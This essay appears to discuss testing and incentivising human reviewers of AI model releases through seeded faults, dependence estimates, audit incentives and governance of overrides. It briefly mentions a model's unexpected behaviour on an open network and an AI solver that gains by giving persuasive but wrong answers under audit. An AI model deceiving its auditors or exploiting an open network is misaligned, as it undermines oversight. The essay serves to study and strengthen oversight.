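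Comparing transcripts between organisations can reveal faults that reviewers inside one organisation do not question. CAISI learned from transcripts that other evaluators had posted that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, with internet access while they ran it without. NIST's advice is still developing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026 and describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

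A second review can prove that a stage missed something, but it is a poor measure of how much the stage missed, because the second reviewers miss faults too. Measuring this also requires many transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed violations for a usable estimate of a scanner's catch rate, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains a violation. They struggled to reach 100 even after choosing transcripts that the scanners had flagged.

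### What to plant, and how to get it out again

Planting faults gets round the shortage. When Mohl and colleagues found few clear violations in the transcripts they were using to develop their scanners, they altered some tasks and prompts to create violations and left the rest of each benchmark as it was. They used these only for development and kept them out of the performance figures. A laboratory that wants to test a review team could plant faults like these:

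| Seeded fault | How to plant it | A check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken grader | Change a copy of the scoring script so that it counts unfinished tasks as passes | Score 20 transcripts by hand and compare |
| Wrong model checkpoint (a saved version of the model) | Label an earlier version's results with the candidate's name | Compare the identifiers in the logs, or rerun a few tasks |
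| Open network path | Let an idle test machine reach one outside address that the coordinator controls | Try to reach an outside address before the first run |
| Corrupted score table | Leave the failed runs out of one average | Recalculate the average from the individual results |

The fault must be in material that the team receives. A team that gets only transcripts may have no way to discover a broken grader, so its failure to find one doesn't measure its diligence. But the failure does show that the handoff needs more material.

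Real faults are good models for the faults planted in a test. Mohl and colleagues found several in CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. In one task, the agent was supposed to run a series of programs and read the labels off the final plot, but the labels were already written in the plotting code. In another, the grader marked "light blue" wrong because the expected answer was "blue".

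A seeded fault that nobody removes is a real fault, so a coordinator outside the teams under test needs strict rules:

1. The coordinator plants faults only in copies, never in the model itself or the original results. Nobody runs a model on a machine with a deliberately open network path.
2. A sealed register lists the exact location of each seed and the original content. A second person keeps a copy in case the coordinator is away.
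3. Once the last stage under test has recorded its verdict, the coordinator reveals every seed, including those that nobody found, and restores the originals.
4. The teams check the restored material at the same places, in case a seed was hiding a real fault.
5. Somebody other than the coordinator compares the restored files with the originals. The release decision waits until this person has accounted for every entry in the register.

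If a team stops work because of a seed, the delay is a drawback of the test. The coordinator can keep the delay short by running the test on a finished evaluation, although reviewers may behave differently when no release depends on the answer.

### A million fake weapons at an airport

Airports have planted faults on a much larger scale. Many use *threat image projection*, which inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to re-examine the bag without the fake image.

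Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of at least 0.7, provided that screeners caught fewer than 90% of them on average. When most screeners catch almost every image, their scores are too similar to tell them apart.

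A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but 0.8 or preferably 0.9 is advisable when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. The researchers found that reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old test's reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. If a 100-image test has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390.

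A laboratory could hardly collect that many results for each reviewer. With five releases a year and four seeds in each, a reviewer would need five years to reach 100. The laboratory could more realistically measure a whole stage, or plant faults in small items that reviewers see every day.

The study's most encouraging result is that scores on the fake images predicted the outcomes of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A manager can therefore learn something about performance on real faults from performance on artificial ones. Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2017 Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Screeners in a different study thought about a third of the fake images in cabin baggage looked unrealistic.

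Planted images also change how people work. Real bombs are extremely rare, and people are worse at noticing things they seldom see. At the airport in the study, 2.9% of bags contained a fake threat, and the screeners knew the system was measuring them. A laboratory that seeds faults continuously may get the same benefit, but a single announced test will probably overstate how well the team checks in an ordinary week.

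### Separating shared difficulty from priming

Seeded faults can also show why a second stage misses what the first one missed. Suppose a coordinator plants 100 faults, each in a different item, and the first stage misses 20. Two groups of second-stage reviewers then examine the items. One group sees no verdicts and the other sees whether the first stage approved each item. The blind group misses 20 of the 100 faults overall, so its ordinary miss rate is also 20%. The results for the 20 faults that the first stage missed are different:

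| Second stage | Misses out of 20 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| If it were fully independent | 4 | 20% |
| Blind | 8 | 40% |
| Shown the approval | 12 | 60% |

The blind group lets through 4 more faults than an independent check would. This group has not seen the approval, so its extra misses are likely because the faults the first stage missed were hard ones, or because both stages use similar tests. Showing the approval adds another 4 escapes. Hiding the verdict would prevent 4 of the 12 escapes, and using different tests might prevent 4 more. The remaining 4 would escape even if the checks were independent.

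These numbers are too small to prove any of this. If both groups really missed 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of 4 or more about 27% of the time. If the true rates are 40% and 60%, a test with 20 faults in each group has only about a one in four chance of detecting the difference. To have an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level, each group must review about 97 faults that the first stage missed:

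(1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 97

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.5 is the average of the two miss rates. A first stage that misses 20% of seeded faults would have to review about 485 of them to produce 97 misses. The coordinator can save effort by building a library of faults that first-stage reviewers have missed and planting those directly at the handoff.

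The calculation also assumes that every fault is equally likely to be noticed, which can be badly wrong. In *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance*, Fosshage had 24 novice checkers watch somebody assemble Lego patterns containing 14 planted faults. The work was for Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapons and sometimes has one person watch another's assembly for errors. The checkers noticed about 62% of the faults, but the rate for individual faults ranged from 8% to 100%. They nearly always spotted parts in the wrong arrangement but usually missed a piece with the wrong markings.

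Fosshage chose the number of participants by assuming one average detection rate for all faults, and the experiment could not settle its main question of whether a checklist helps. A laboratory should therefore report results by type of fault and give both groups the same mixture of faults. If one group happened to get more of the subtle faults, the resulting difference in detection could easily look like an effect of priming.

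Identifying a team that isn't looking at all takes far fewer seeds than the hundreds needed to measure the effect of priming. A diligent second stage that misses 40% of hard faults has only a 2.6% chance of missing four in a row, if the four are unrelated, so a manager can learn a good deal from four well-chosen seeds.

### The nuclear industry's dependence formulas

A designer without hundreds of seeded faults may want to borrow an estimate. The best-known source is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). Its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), estimates how likely operators are to fail at a series of tasks. When one task affects another, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time.

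With two checks, N is the second check's miss rate when that check is independent. The right-hand columns use N = 0.2 and the 20 faults from the example above.

| Dependence | Chance that the second check misses, if the first missed | With N = 0.2 | Escapes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 | 4 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.24 | 4.8 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.31 | 6.3 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.60 | 12 |
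| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |

All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a) × N, where a is the degree of dependence. It is as if the second checker copied the first in a fraction a of cases and worked independently in the rest. That fraction is 5% at low dependence, 14.3% at moderate and 50% at high.

These percentages rest on judgement. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook documented no technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Analysts also use judgement to choose the level of dependence, and when the second check is good, the estimate depends almost entirely on that choice. If an independent checker would miss only 1% of faults, assuming moderate dependence raises this to 15%, and assuming high dependence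 raises it to just over 50%.

Yang and Park derive a way to calculate the degree of dependence from test results. If the first check misses w faults and both checks miss m of those, then

a = (m − w × N) ÷ (w × (1 − N))

In the seeded example, the blind group's figure is (8 − 4) ÷ 16 = 25%, which is between the moderate and high levels. The figure for the group that saw the approval is (12 − 4) ÷ 16 = 50%, exactly the high level. But with only 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for that 50% runs from about 20% to 76%.

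Yang and Park tried the method on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their published examples range from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and they had to assume the base error rate. They describe the analysis as preliminary. They found less dependence when the two actions were in different parts of the control display, but more when the actions involved different kinds of thinking, perhaps because these were steps in a single task.

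The formulas are therefore better for exploring a range than for predicting a result. A designer could calculate how many faults would escape at moderate and high dependence, and ask whether the release would still be acceptable at high dependence. It would be a mistake to assume low dependence because the two teams sit in different buildings, and then report the calculated figure as a measurement.

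### Estimating the faults that nobody found

When two blind checks cover the same work, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed, without the need to seed any. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many they recapture.

Suppose one stage finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 15 are the same. The first stage found 15 of the second stage's 20, which suggests that it catches 75% of faults. If its 30 are 75% of the total, there are 40 faults in all:

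30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40

Together the stages found 35 different faults (30 + 20 − 15), so an estimated 5 remain. The estimate is rough because there are so few faults, and a 95% range for the total runs from 35, meaning none remain, to about 46.

The estimate is too low if the checks are dependent, because the stages then find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones. In the seeded example, each stage found 80 of the 100 faults when blind, and both found the same 68. The formula gives a total of 94. The stages found 92 between them, so the formula suggests that about 2 faults remain, but the true number is 8.

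Priming makes the estimate misleadingly low. If the second stage only confirms 20 of the 30 faults on the first stage's list, the overlap is 20 and the formula gives a total of 30 × 20 ÷ 20 = 30. That would mean no faults remain to be found, but the second stage has provided no evidence about what the first one missed. The estimate will be too high if the two stages concentrate on different subjects, because their findings will have little overlap.

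Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same fault. Wrongly matching them increases the overlap and makes the work look safer, so the person who matches the reports should have no stake in the release. That person should also record doubtful cases so that others can recalculate the total with and without them.

### Faults that nobody can plant

Reviewers can only plant faults that they have imagined. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to plant a model that behaved as Claude Mythos 5 did on an open network. Planted faults based on past incidents mainly test whether a team has learned to look for those faults, so a team can find all of them and still have no test for the next problem.

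A seed also needs a clear right answer, and many real warnings, such as the GPT‑4o testers' vague complaint, don't have one. The coordinator could plant a slightly worse personality by substituting a different version of the model, but would then have to decide how vague a complaint could be and still count as finding it.

Seeded faults alone don't measure false holds, because a team could find every seed by objecting to everything. The team would be more tempted to do this if managers paid it for the seeds it found. Some airport systems that screen checked baggage insert whole images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. A laboratory can similarly measure false holds by including items that several people have examined closely and judged sound.

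The coordinator removes the seeds before the release decision, so the test also can't show whether the decision-maker would have acted on a finding or overruled it. It can show whether the finding would have reached the decision-maker. To check this, the coordinator should keep the draft summary that each team wrote before the seeds were removed, and look for faults that a reviewer recorded but the summary left out.

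## Choosing measures that reward checking

A seeded test can show that a team has stopped checking, but the team has little reason to start again if its managers still judge it by how much work it passes on. In the earlier example, the team gives up 1 to make a check and gains 0.12 from it, and dropping the throughput measure raises the gain only to 0.20. To make up the difference, the company has to reward checking or penalise skipped checks, so it needs a way to measure whether the team checks.

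### Five candidate measures

| Measure | What it rewards | How a team can game it | How soon it shows a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults caught | Finding faults, but also receiving poor work | Report trivial faults, or split one fault into several | Months, because a diligent team also finds few |
| Escapes traced back to the team | Preventing harm | Keep vague records and dispute the trace-back | Months or years |
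| Agreement with a blind re-check | Reaching the same verdict as another reviewer | Pass nearly everything | Weeks |
| Seeded faults found | Finding the kinds of fault that the coordinator plants | Learn to recognise seeds | Weeks |
| Documented checks | Producing records | Write the record without doing the check | At once if the record is missing, perhaps never if it is false |

Suppose a team reviews 50 small items a month, such as training environments, and has stopped checking them. With the example's figures, one item in 400 leads to an escape that the company traces to this team (0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2), so the first such escape takes about eight months on average. If one item in ten contains a seeded fault, the team misses about five seeded faults in the first month. The number of real faults it finds drops to zero at once, but a diligent team would find only two a month on average, and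 none in 13% of months. That number also falls when the previous team improves, even if this team checks just as carefully.

Scoring teams by how often they agree with a blind re-check can favour a careless team over a diligent one. Suppose 5% of items are faulty, and the re-checker catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. A team that passes everything will agree with the re-checker 91% of the time. A diligent team with the same error rates as the re-checker will agree only 89% of the time, because each raises false alarms that the other doesn't. The company should instead have somebody settle each disagreement, then count the team's confirmed misses and false holds.

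Documented checks are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to fake. The children's hospitals described earlier had high compliance but almost no independent checking. Line references like those in the sealed handoff make a record harder to fake.

### When output doubled and reverts stayed flat

A recent case shows how hard it is to judge reviewing by the faults found later. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer, a throughput measure. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

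Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

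It is tempting to conclude that reviewing held up, since a revert is roughly an escape that somebody noticed. But the share of reverts depends on three things:

share of reverts ≈ (share of changes with a fault) × (share of those faults that someone notices) × (share of noticed faults that developers undo instead of patching)

If 4% of changes have a fault, people notice half of the faults and developers undo half of the changes with noticed faults, then developers undo 1% of all changes. They also undo 1% if 8% of changes have a fault but people notice only a quarter of the faults, and developers still undo half of those changes. People who barely read the code before merging it may also be slower to notice faults afterwards.

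Other figures from the company are mixed. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. But in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

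He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The data don't show whether the automated reviewers did the job well, the human reviewers never caught much, or more faults are getting through unnoticed. Seeded faults and a blind re-review of changes merged before and after the target would help distinguish these possibilities.

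The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers don't seem to have become lazy, and a bonus for checking would not have given them more hours.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside the target for output. Coverage alone would be a poor measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. Among those written without AI, the share with a human review stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to June 2026, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level. Comments on AI-assisted changes fell to 36% of that level. Some of the decline may only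 reflect longer or more routine code, but a manager who tracked only coverage would not have seen it.

### What a bounty or a penalty has to be worth

Suppose the company pays the team a bounty for each real fault it finds. A check finds one in 4% of items, and each find is already worth 3 to the team after the lost credit. So checking pays when

0.04 × (3 + bounty) > 1

and the bounty must exceed 22. If the company plants a seeded fault in one item in ten and penalises each miss, a check that finds 80% of seeds pays when

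0.12 + 0.1 × 0.8 × penalty > 1

and the penalty must exceed 11. This assumes that the team loses no credit for holding an item because of a seed. If it does lose the usual 2, the figure is 13.

The same method gives the amounts for the other measures. The re-check in the third row covers a fifth of the items and finds 80% of the faults that the team missed.

| Arrangement | How often one check changes the payment | Amount needed |
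|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each real fault found | 1 item in 25 | 22 |
| Penalty for each escape traced to the team | 1 item in 500 | 540 |
| Penalty for each miss that a blind re-check finds | 1 item in 156 | 143 |
| Penalty for each missed seed | 1 item in 12.5 | 11 |

The penalty for a missed seed can be small because seeds are frequent and the coordinator always knows who missed them. A penalty of 540 for an escape is more than five times the one in the original example, and a team might reasonably see it as bad luck.

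Another advantage of seeds is that the company doesn't need to know how good the incoming work is. If the share of faulty items falls from 5% to 1%, the bounty has to rise from 22 to 122, but the penalty for a missed seed only has to rise from 11 to about 12. That penalty would be 12.5 even if the work never contained a real fault. A bounty therefore loses its effect when the previous team is doing well, which is also when a second team is most likely to stop looking.

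Diligent people still miss a fifth of the seeds, so a penalty of 11 per missed seed costs them 0.22 per item. The company can instead pay 11 for each seed found, which gives the same incentive but costs the company 0.88 per item, the same as bounties of 22.

### Recognised seeds and trivial faults

These amounts assume that the team can find a seed only by doing the check. If every seeded file has an unusual modification date, the team can find the seeds by sorting by date and ignore the other files. When the team can recognise a share r of the seeds without checking, the penalty has to exceed 11 ÷ (1 − r), which is 22 if it recognises half and 110 if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, no penalty is large enough, and the gain from a real check is back to 0.12.

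Scores alone don't show whether a team checked its items or just recognised the seeds. A team that recognises every seed scores 100%, higher than a diligent team that might find only 80%. A near-perfect score is therefore a reason to have someone re-check a few of the team's unseeded items. The coordinator can also give a colleague who has not seen the register ten minutes to pick out the seeds from a mixed pile, and discard any that the colleague spots by their appearance.

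Bounties go wrong more easily. Suppose the company pays 25 for any fault, and half of all items contain a formatting error that takes an effort of 0.1 to spot. Looking for formatting errors earns the team 12.4 per item, while a proper check earns 0.12 (0.04 × 28 − 1). The company could pay only for serious faults, but then someone with no stake in the bounty has to decide which faults are serious.

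A bounty also encourages false holds. A groundless report loses the team 2 in credit, so with a bounty of 25 it is worth trying whenever the chance that the company accepts it is above 8%. Charging the team 10 for each rejected report would discourage this, but it would also penalize honest mistakes. If a real check wrongly flags 5% of sound items, a diligent team loses 0.57 per item through the charge and the lost credit, and the bounty has to exceed 36 for checking to be worthwhile. With the charge and a bounty of 37, a groundless report is worth trying only when its chance of acceptance is above about 26%, but the company pays more for every fault and still has to judge reports carefully.

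### Feedback without money

Rewarding checking may not require money. In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants did several tasks at once, one of which was to monitor an automated system and cross-check its work. Some worked alone and others with a partner. The experimenters told some pairs to expect an evaluation of only the team's performance. The other pairs expected individual feedback after the experiment.

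People working in pairs who expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person. Partners who expected individual feedback each performed about as well as people working alone, and together they outperformed individuals.

A hypothetical example shows why a 25% drop matters so much. If a person working alone finds 80% of failures, a partner who finds 25% fewer finds 60%. If partners miss failures independently, two who each find 60% will together find 84%, while two who keep up their effort will find 96%.

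Two aviation studies described by Cymek also fit this pattern. Pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. The researchers could only speculate that people had checked less, whereas the later experiments recorded each cross-check directly.

The partners in these experiments worked at the same time rather than in sequence. A single session also can't show whether the effect of feedback lasts for months, and the effect may wear off if bad scores have no consequences. An AI laboratory would also have to plant faults or pay for re-checks to give its reviewers individual feedback.

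### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the standard system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, while a proper audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a scheme with four parts:

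- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits and took the same readings at the same places. Auditors knew the percentage, but nobody announced these *back-checks* beforehand.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

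The scheme made the audits much more truthful. At plants under the standard system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance with the pollution limit. Auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors, so the scheme had not simply attracted more honest people. The plants also responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

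The economists' evaluation report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), puts the flat fee in the first year at 45,000 rupees, or about $960. Plants under the standard system that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. In the second year, the researchers sorted auditors into three groups by accuracy and paid them 35,000, 40,000 and 52,500 rupees. Back-checks cost about $180 per plant per year, and the additional audit work about $400.

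The experiment can't show which part of the scheme worked, because every treated plant got all four parts. Auditors may have become honest because the plants could no longer dismiss them, because somebody might repeat their readings, or because the higher fee gave them more to lose. Duflo and colleagues have evidence from outside the randomised comparison that accuracy pay had its own effect in the second year. A company that copied only the accuracy pay would be relying on weaker evidence than the main result.

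There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect inside an AI laboratory. The auditors in Gujarat had been writing false reports to please their customers, which is a worse problem than trusting a colleague too much. A back-check of a pollution reading also has a fairly clear right answer, as does a re-check of an evaluator's benchmark score, but a re-check of a judgement about a model's personality does not.

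A separate part of the experiment suggests that counting checks is not enough. The regulator increased its own inspections at randomly chosen plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. These plants received more citations but not significantly more of the costly sanctions. In preliminary results, the estimated reduction in their pollution was about half that of the audit scheme and was not statistically significant.

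The economists also considered something close to a seeded fault. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that makes a monitor responsible for monitoring, even when the work is costly and nobody else sees what the monitor observes. Duflo and colleagues illustrate the idea with an owner who slips an extra $20 into a cash register to see whether the cashier reports a surplus. In Gujarat this would have meant asking plants to pollute more, which the researchers thought impractical, so they considered back-checks the next best option. A review coordinator doesn't have this problem, because they can plant a fault in a copy and remove it again.

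Duflo and colleagues also argue against saving money with rare back-checks and huge penalties. When there are few back-checks, an auditor needs to bribe fewer people and gains more from each bribe. Bribery is probably not the main worry in a laboratory, but rare checks with large penalties would cause milder problems there too. In the earlier example, seeding one item in a hundred instead of one in ten would require a penalty of 110 for each miss. With so large a penalty, people would look hard for hints about where the seeds were, and managers would hesitate to impose it.

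### Deciding on the checks in advance

So far the calculations have treated the quality of the incoming work as fixed. But if the company penalises developers more heavily for faults, they will presumably submit better work, and the reviewers will have less to find. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, work this out for two AI models in training. A solver produces answers and can gain by giving a persuasive but wrong one. An auditor decides whether to inspect, which has a cost. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the two rates are:

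rate of auditing = (solver's gain from misbehaving) ÷ (gap between its reward and its punishment)

rate of good conduct = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

If the solver gains 2 by misbehaving and the gap between its reward and its punishment is 10, the auditor inspects 20% of the answers. If a heavier punishment widens the gap to 20, the auditor inspects only 10%. If the auditor gains 5 for a catch, loses 1 for an audit and loses 3 for a false alarm, the solver behaves well half the time. That rate doesn't appear to depend on the solver's punishment, because the drop in auditing cancels the deterrent effect of a heavier punishment. Reducing the false-alarm penalty from 3 to 1 raises the rate to 67%.

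This strange result applies to people only within limits. The equilibrium is unstable, so the two sides may never settle there, and Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards continually during training. The solver also misbehaves deliberately, while many faults in a candidate model are honest mistakes. But the direction of the effect on auditing matches the inequality. If heavier penalties for developers halve the share of faulty items, the reviewers' gain from checking falls from 0.12 to 0.06.

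The company can set the amount of checking before anyone starts work. Gao, Lu and Yang (2026) model this for financial auditors in *Audit the Auditors*. In their model, an auditor reports on a project, and a verifier acting for the investors can then verify any clean report. If the verifier waits for the report before deciding whether to verify it, verification will often seem a waste of money, because a clean report is usually right. The auditor foresees this and makes less effort. The auditor works harder if the verifier commits to a level of verification in advance.

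The model's equations give the following results when the verifier's and the auditor's incentives are both 0.8, on scales that run from 0 to 1:

| Verifier | Bad projects the auditor catches | Auditor's misses that the verifier catches | Bad projects that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides after the report, with no other information | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| Commits in advance | 19% | 48% | 42% |
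| Decides after the report, knowing which projects are bad | 32% | 80% | 14% |

Commitment helps a verifier who has no other information, but a sufficiently well-informed verifier does better by using judgement. If a heavier penalty doubles the auditor's incentive from 0.4 to 0.8, the uninformed verifier who decides afterwards lowers its checking rate slightly, from 38% to 37%, much like the auditor in the other model. The committed verifier raises its rate from 44% to 48%, because each check now has more influence on the auditor.

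For a review pipeline, this suggests announcing a fixed rate of blind re-checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and keeping the choice of items secret. The company can add further checks where it has a specific reason for suspicion, such as an implausibly short review. The fixed rate will be hard to maintain, because the company will be tempted to skip re-checks when a release is late and the team has a good record. Once the team knows that the company skips them, most of the deterrent effect is lost.

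### The case for flat pay

A serious objection to all of these schemes is that people will pursue whatever the company measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor did his best work for a fixed fee, and a company could likewise pay its reviewers a flat salary, stop measuring throughput and trust them to check.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, give a version of the objection for scientific publishing. Authors divide their effort between being right and looking right, and looking right helps only when reviewers don't verify the work. In their model, an author stops trying to be right when

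(share of work that reviewers don't verify) × (return to looking right) ≥ (return to the first effort at being right)

If the two returns are 2 and 1, this happens when reviewers verify half of the papers or fewer. AI writing tools raise the return to looking right, so reviewers have to verify more papers to prevent it. You et al. also cite a trial at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, where an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could fool it with fabricated justifications. A reviewer who has to document her checks could also fabricate the documentation.

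This is a strong argument against rewarding documented checks, but a much weaker one against seeds. If a team can't recognise a seed, it has to look for faults to find one, so it can hardly appear diligent without being diligent. The remedy that You and colleagues propose is also more verification rather than less measurement.

Flat pay doesn't stop people from being measured either. Everyone in the company can see when a release is late, and whoever delayed it will hear about it, even if no bonus depends on the date. If nobody measures the checking, people will notice only the delay.

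Flat pay also relies on conscience, which varies between people. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely an employer monitored call-centre staff. A significant fraction shirked when monitoring fell, as a purely selfish person would, but a substantial proportion did not respond. How employees responded was related to how well they thought their employer treated them in general. The inequality therefore understates how willing many reviewers are to check, and a company that fines conscientious people for missed seeds may lose some of the goodwill it depends on.

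Flat pay and measurement can go together, though. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A laboratory could sensibly start by paying reviewers a flat salary, no longer judging them by throughput, and giving each of them private feedback on seeded faults and blind re-checks. If a reviewer keeps missing seeded faults, the manager should first find out whether the reviewer had enough time and the right material. If feedback is not enough, the laboratory can add a bonus for finding seeded faults, which is easier to introduce later than to take away.

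## Deciding whom the checkers answer to

Reviewers get their feedback and pay from a manager, who may also have to release the model by a certain date. Private feedback on seeded faults will do little to help a team if that manager can cut its tests short or release the model over its objections. The pipeline's designers must therefore decide who directs each team of checkers and who can overrule its findings.

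Three questions are worth asking about any arrangement: who sets the deadline, budget and scope of a check; who can overrule a hold; and whether anyone records the overruling. The table gives the likely answers for five arrangements. A company can change most of these answers by writing different rules.

| Arrangement | Who sets the deadline, budget and scope | Who can overrule a hold | Record of the overruling |
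|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the release team | The manager responsible for the launch | The same manager | Perhaps a chat message |
| Separate internal team with power to hold a release | An executive above both teams, though the launch date may fix the deadline | That executive | A written decision, if the rules require one |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | A board committee | The board, though auditors seldom hold a release themselves | Board minutes, which outsiders rarely see |
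| Outside evaluators | A contract with the laboratory | The laboratory, which can release the model anyway | Public only if the contract lets the evaluators publish it |
| No separate stage, because the producer owns quality | The producer | The producer's own manager | None, unless the company investigates escapes |

### Inside the release team or beside it

Evaluators inside the release team know the most about the model. They hear which late change worried the engineers, and they can fix a broken test without arranging a meeting. But the manager responsible for the launch date also decides how long they have and how much their objections count. She can overrule them without suppressing anything, by deciding each time, usually correctly, that the remaining doubt isn't worth another week.

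A separate team that reports to a different executive avoids that conflict in day-to-day decisions. The team also needs the power to hold a release, rather than only advise. The people who want to launch then have to make their case to the team, instead of the team having to win an argument with somebody who has a deadline.

Suppose 100 candidate models each have a serious fault. The checkers find the fault in 80 and hold them, but executives overrule 30% of the holds. The company then releases 44 faulty models: 20 that the checkers missed and 24 that they held but executives released. Halving the misses with better tests would reduce the total to 37, while halving the share of holds overruled would reduce it to 32. A company that often overrules its checkers may therefore gain more from changing who can overrule them than from improving the tests.

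Checkers sometimes hold sound work, so overruling them is sometimes correct. A workable rule is that a hold stands until a named executive lifts it in writing, quoting the checkers' finding and giving a reason. Somebody can later compare the overruled holds with what happened after release to see whether the checkers raise too many false alarms or the executive dismisses holds too quickly.

A company can also weaken a checking team without overruling it, for example by giving it only half the staff it asked for. Even with a veto, the team will then find few problems to block a launch over. The time allowed for the check should start on the day the team receives the complete material, so that a late handoff delays the launch instead of shortening the check. The release team should be able to add tests to the scope but not remove any.

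### A line to the board

Internal auditors who report to a board committee can examine the chief executive's own decisions, which other internal teams can hardly do. But boards meet only a few times a year, and few auditors know how to read an agent's transcript, so internal auditors are better suited to testing the pipeline than to putting a particular model on hold. For example, they could run the seeded tests or compare a team's findings with the summary given to the decision-maker.

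OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the release decision to executives and give their boards some role above them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, and the company designed it to meet the baseline requirements of laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which became an independent board committee in 2024. It can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. The most important, in the campaign's view, obliges directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions.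 In principle this rule stops a director from weighing lost revenue against a safety concern, but it would be hard to enforce unless directors write down their reasons.

OpenAI's committee can intervene in any release, but it has to learn of the problem in time and choose to act. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust are required to take a position only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with other developers' risks. Neither company appears to publish a list of holds and overrulings, so outsiders can't tell how often executives set aside their checkers' findings.

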